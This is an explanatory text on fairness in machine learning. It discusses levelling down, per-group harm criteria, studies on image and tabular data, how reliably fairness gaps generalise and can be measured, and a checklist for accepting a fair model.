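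Levelling down means narrowing a disparity by making outcomes worse for some group and better for none. A clear example is reaching parity solely by refusing more people in group A. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term more broadly in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, to mean any loss to one group that isn't necessary for another group's gain.

By their definition, the most accurate parity rule also levels down. The bank could approve B's applicants at 0.45 and change nothing else, which would leave a 20-point gap and 69.5% accuracy. Refusing A's applicants at 0.6 closes the rest of the gap but doesn't benefit B. If the bank has money for only 600 loans, the rule no longer levels down, because refusing applicants in A frees the money for the approvals in B.

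Tan and colleagues state a stricter test, the no-harm criterion:

R_g(new model) ≤ R_g(baseline), for every group g

R_g is the average risk in group g, and whether a group gains or loses depends on what the developer counts as risk. If risk means the error rate, the most accurate parity rule makes both groups worse off. The error rate rises from 26% to 30% in A and from 33% to 35% in B, even though B gets 100 more loans. If risk means the share of good borrowers refused, the same rule raises it from 9% to 27% in A but lowers it from 43% to 24% in B. Reaching parity solely by approving more borrowers in B doesn't raise the share of good borrowers refused in either group, but it raises B's error rate to 43%.

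No rule could pass the error-rate test here and still narrow the gap, because reversing any baseline decision adds expected errors in the applicant's group. A fairer model can pass only if the baseline is less accurate than it could be, as in Tan's photograph experiments, where distorting the training images raised accuracy for every group. The error rate is a sensible measure of harm for a diagnosis, but developers should also count approvals when the decision is about a loan or a job.

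### Early warnings from photographs and text

The first strong evidence that fairness methods can make predictions worse for every group came from image models. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested penalties, adversarial training, oversampling and other methods on CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. The methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates but lowered accuracy for both groups. All but one also lowered the true-positive rates.

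Their own method generates extra training images by blending the features of similar photographs. With 10,000 training images and two groups, it raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the gap in true-positive rates between the groups widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would have rejected a slightly more accurate model.

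A real trade-off appeared when people were divided into four groups by gender and true label. On the full training set of 160,000 images, a version that concentrated on the weakest group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) studied combinations of up to four attributes in photographs and text. The table shows the lowest and highest false-positive rates of any group on CelebA. The disparity measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups' true-negative rates, so a lower value is fairer.

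| Method | Best-off group | Worst-off group | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| FairGrad (learned group weights) | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |

FairGrad made more errors than ordinary training in both the best-off and the worst-off group, but had a lower disparity. The difference in disparity is smaller than the variation between runs, and even a reliable reduction in disparity of this kind would have helped neither group. Adversarial training did better for both groups.

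Maheshwari counts a method as levelling down if it does worse than ordinary training for either the best-off or the worst-off group, so the count includes methods that help the worst-off group but harm the best-off. Maheshwari also proposes a combined score in which lower means fairer, but part of it is the best-off group's error rate divided by the worst-off group's. That ratio is 1 when the groups are equal and falls as they move apart, so this part of the score improves as inequality grows. Reporting each group's error rate avoids this problem.

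Fairness methods also helped less as the number of groups grew. On CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's rate over ordinary training by 26 points with one attribute and by 3 points with four. With more attributes, each group has fewer training examples.

### Gains and losses on tabular data

On tabular data, fairness methods usually move benefits from one group to another. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (August 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks, built from the Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS data and four kinds of model. They ran every combination 20 times with different random splits.

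The 32 tasks with a single attribute gave 256 combinations of method and task. The privileged group's selection rate (the share who get the favourable prediction) fell significantly in 133 of them and rose in 19. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 164 and fell in 8. The next table gives the average change in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | True-positive rate, privileged | True-positive rate, unprivileged |
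|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairSMOTE (synthetic records) | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| FairMask (relabelled attributes) | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

The gains and losses in this pattern don't cancel out, although Chen and colleagues call it zero-sum. FairSMOTE raised the unprivileged group's true-positive rate by more than twice as much as it lowered the privileged group's. The averages also aren't weighted by group size.

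The unprivileged group's selection rate rose by a "large" effect in 38% to 84% of tasks, depending on the method, and the privileged group's rate fell by a large effect in 31% to 63%. The measure of effect size, Cliff's δ, compares every run with the method to every run without it and shows how consistently the rate is higher or lower. A small change that recurs in nearly every run therefore counts as large. For example, FairMask's effect on the privileged group was large in 31% of tasks, although the average change was only 1.5 points.

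The pattern also held in the 12 tasks with two attributes, where seven methods gave 84 combinations of task and method. The selection rate for the least privileged of the four groups rose in 57 combinations and fell in 4. The rate for the most privileged group fell in 41 and rose in 15.

Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the image results because their models fit the training data less closely. Their models made errors on 9% of the training records, while large image networks make almost none. Each group's gain or loss was also similar on training and test data. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying model size.

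### Applying a method to one group only

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unprivileged group could gain without anyone else losing. They used MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with altered sensitive attributes, then combines their predictions. They used MirrorFair's predictions only for the unprivileged group and kept the baseline's for everyone else.

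Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of the 32 single-attribute tasks and lowered it in one. The unprivileged group did equally well in 31. Accuracy was better in two tasks, worse in two and no different in the rest. But the demographic-parity gap was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in one, and precision was worse in six and better in none.

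The privileged group necessarily keeps its benefits here, because its predictions don't change. It is unclear who is made worse off by the extra favourable decisions. The overall selection rate rose by an average of 3.3 points over the baseline with one attribute and 8.1 with two. Chen and colleagues describe the increase as only 1 point, but that figure is relative to MirrorFair.

In the loan example, if the bank also approves B's applicants at 0.45 but no one else, it makes 100 more loans and has 55 more defaults, and a 20-point gap remains. Closing the gap without refusing anyone in A takes 200 more loans and adds 125 defaults. If the bank can fund those loans, it bears the burden instead of applicants in A. If it can fund only 600 loans, it has to refuse some applicants to approve others.

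Chen and colleagues say that more favourable predictions need no extra social resources in tasks such as predicting reoffending. More releases don't use up a fixed number of places, but some of the people released will reoffend and harm others. The method avoids a direct loss to the privileged group only where someone else can take on the effects of the extra favourable decisions. It also needs each person's group membership at prediction time.

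A version that raised the unprivileged group's selection rate to match the privileged group's was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

### The case against parity as a target

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that levelling down results from how developers choose fair models. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't set their level, so developers pick the most accurate model that satisfies parity. That model reverses uncertain decisions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

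They illustrate this with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could first reclassify the least certain "low-risk" Black patients as high-risk, which would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. It would then reclassify some white patients as low-risk to reach equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy. As a result of this second step, the hospital would miss more cancers among white patients and find no more among Black patients.

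Equality alone can also be a poor remedy in law. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents then had equal access, but Mittelstadt and colleagues count the closure as an injury to social solidarity.

They propose minimum rates instead, requiring every group to have at least a stated selection rate, recall or precision. Making a better-off group worse off does not help meet this requirement. In the loan example, a minimum approval rate of 60% leads the bank to set B's approval threshold at 0.45 and leave A's unchanged. B gets as many loans as under full parity, and accuracy is 2 points higher, at 69.5%. A minimum of 80% closes the gap between A and B, but accuracy falls to 65.5%.

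On the Adult data, raising the minimum selection rate had the same effect. The women's rate rose until it met the men's, and then both rose together. These curves come from the training data because the test results were noisier, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how reliably it works on new people. A minimum rate also needs a second requirement, since a bank could meet any minimum approval rate by approving everyone.

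The case for parity is stronger when places are limited. A university with 500 places can't admit more women without admitting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where it removes an entrenched advantage over a scarce good. Their example is US colleges that can't afford to fund women's sport at the level of their most prestigious men's teams. They also accept it as a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage.

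They think such reasons rarely apply to machine learning, partly because a classifier has no information about how many places exist. But the people who use the classifier usually know, and jobs, university places and loans from a fixed budget are limited. Cancer screening can be limited too, as in their own example of a health authority with a fixed screening capacity. If follow-up scans are scarce, finding more cancers in one group can mean missing some in another.

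Another reason to lower a group's rate is that the labels may be wrong. If staff recorded some of group A's defaulted loans as repaid, part of A's lead comes from that error, and refusing A's weakest applicants may correct it. A minimum true-positive rate would rely on the same faulty labels. Developers who want parity for either reason should say which one and publish both groups' rates, because the gap alone doesn't show whether the reason applies.

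### Meeting a limit in training and missing it afterwards

A model can satisfy a fairness limit on its training records and violate it on new ones. The problem is worst for large networks. If a network labels every training photograph correctly, its true-positive rate is 100% in every group, so an equal-opportunity penalty is zero and doesn't change the model. On new photographs, the network might be right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another.

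Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels, bias (error that remains because the model can't fit the pattern) and variance (error from fitting one particular training sample). For simple models, most of the error is noise and bias, which both show up in training. For large image networks, noise and bias are close to zero, so the gap between groups on new data is roughly the difference in their variances, which can't be seen in the training data.

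Once a network memorises its training labels, a fairness penalty has no effect if it uses a criterion that a perfect classifier satisfies, such as equal opportunity or equalized odds. A demographic parity penalty still has an effect if the groups' base rates differ, because the network's approval rates then differ too. Zietlow and colleagues recommend measuring the worst-off group's error on held-out data and collecting more examples from that group.

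Another remedy is to enforce the limit on records not used to train the model. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) treat the penalty weight like any other setting that developers choose on validation data. The bank would split its records in two, train the model on the first set, and adjust the weight as in the Lagrangian method, using the gap measured on the second set.

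The second set influences the model only through the penalty weights, one for each limit, which leaves much less room to overfit it. With one dataset, the guarantee on how far the model can exceed its limits weakens as the model gets more complex, whereas with two it depends mainly on the second set. The accuracy guarantee, however, includes the sampling error of both sets. The proofs require either a nearly perfect training procedure or strongly convex losses, and they cover a random mixture of models. Cotter and colleagues report that simpler versions without these guarantees still worked in their experiments.

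The method can fail when a network memorises the first set. A gap between groups on the second set raises the penalty weight, but this has no effect if the penalty on the first set is already zero. Setting a separate threshold for each group on held-out records avoids this problem, provided the bank is allowed to use group membership.

Choosing a fixed penalty weight on validation data is no guarantee either, as Troxell and colleagues' regression tests showed in 2026.

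### How precisely a test can measure the gap

Even with fresh records, a measured gap is only an estimate. For approval rates p_A and p_B among n_A and n_B people, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 · √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

For true-positive rates, n includes only the people who repaid. The table shows the formula's results for the most accurate parity rule, which approves 60% of each group.

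| Test records | Margin, approval gap | Margin, true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in A, 500 in B | ±6.1 points | ±7.2 points |
| 950 in A, 50 in B | ±13.9 points | ±17 points |
| 5,000 in A, 5,000 in B | ±1.9 points | ±2.3 points |

Suppose the bank's limit is 10 points and it measures a 5-point approval gap on 1,000 applicants, half from each group. The confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the bank can't yet conclude that the model meets the limit. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many records. The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for rates close to 0 or 100%. Maheshwari and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random resamples of their test data and smoothed the rates.

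Comparing many groups can also produce large measured gaps by chance. Suppose a model's true approval rate is 60% in each of the 16 groups formed by combining four two-valued attributes, and the test data has 50 people from each group. The highest and lowest measured rates would typically be about 24 percentage points apart. A developer who reports only the largest gap should work out how large it would typically be if the true rates were equal.

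### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the disparity much more than the accuracy. When Maheshwari and colleagues used adversarial training to predict anxiety from written answers, balanced accuracy varied by about 1 point across five runs, but the worst-off group's false-positive rate, which averaged 53%, varied by about 9 points.

Chen and colleagues provide the best recent evidence, with 20 runs for every combination, and their one-group experiment includes an accidental check on their significance test. The unprivileged group got MirrorFair's predictions in both versions, so any difference in its results had to be chance. They found a significant difference in one of 32 tasks. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce 1.6 on average, so the number of false positives was about what it should be. A single significant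 result from a long list of tasks is therefore weak evidence.

The 20 splits reuse the same records, so they show how much results vary within one dataset but not what would happen with next year's applicants.

Choosing the run with the smallest measured gap makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average close to zero. The effect is weaker when all ten models are measured on the same validation records, because their errors are then similar, but it is still a reason to take the final figures from records that weren't used to choose the model.

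### When the applicants change

A fairness limit can also fail because the population changes. Suppose the bank keeps its parity thresholds of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, and next year 100 of B's applicants score 0.45 instead of 0.3. The bank then approves 80% of B and 60% of A, a 20-point gap in B's favour, even though the scores are still exactly right.

If only the sizes of the groups change, the approval gap stays the same. Similarly, Maity and colleagues point out that groups with equal average losses in training will also have equal losses in a new population if each group's average stays the same, but may not if those averages change.

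Some fairness criteria are less affected than others by a given change in the data. Suppose the training data lacks many of group B's repaid loans, but the ones it has are typical. B's true-positive and false-positive rates will be the same in the full population, because each is calculated within one outcome. Its approval rate and accuracy will differ, because both depend on the share of people who repay. A developer who suspects missing records of this kind can therefore trust a measured equalized-odds gap more than a measured approval gap.

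The most useful test set is usually data from the latest period with known outcomes, provided it was not used to train the model or choose its settings. After release, the bank can check approval gaps every month because calculating them doesn't require repayment outcomes. It can estimate true-positive rates only after borrowers have had time to repay, and it will never observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

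### An acceptance checklist

The limit should be written down before training starts, so that nobody can relax it unnoticed. Ramirez and colleagues see the same risk in penalty weights.

| Check before accepting the model | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the measured gap with a limit set before training | Someone relaxed the requirement during tuning |
| List each group's approvals, true-positive rate and error rate beside the baseline's | The gap closed through levelling down |
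| Count total approvals and expected defaults | The model needs more places or money than exist |
| Audit a sample of recorded outcomes in every group | The rates rest on biased labels |
| Measure final decisions on records not used for training, thresholds or penalty weights | The model meets the limit only on data it was fitted to |
| Check that the whole confidence interval for the gap is within the limit | A small group's result was luck |
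| Retrain with several seeds and splits, and report the worst result | The developer picked a lucky run |
| Test on the latest period, and repeat the test after release | The applicants have changed |
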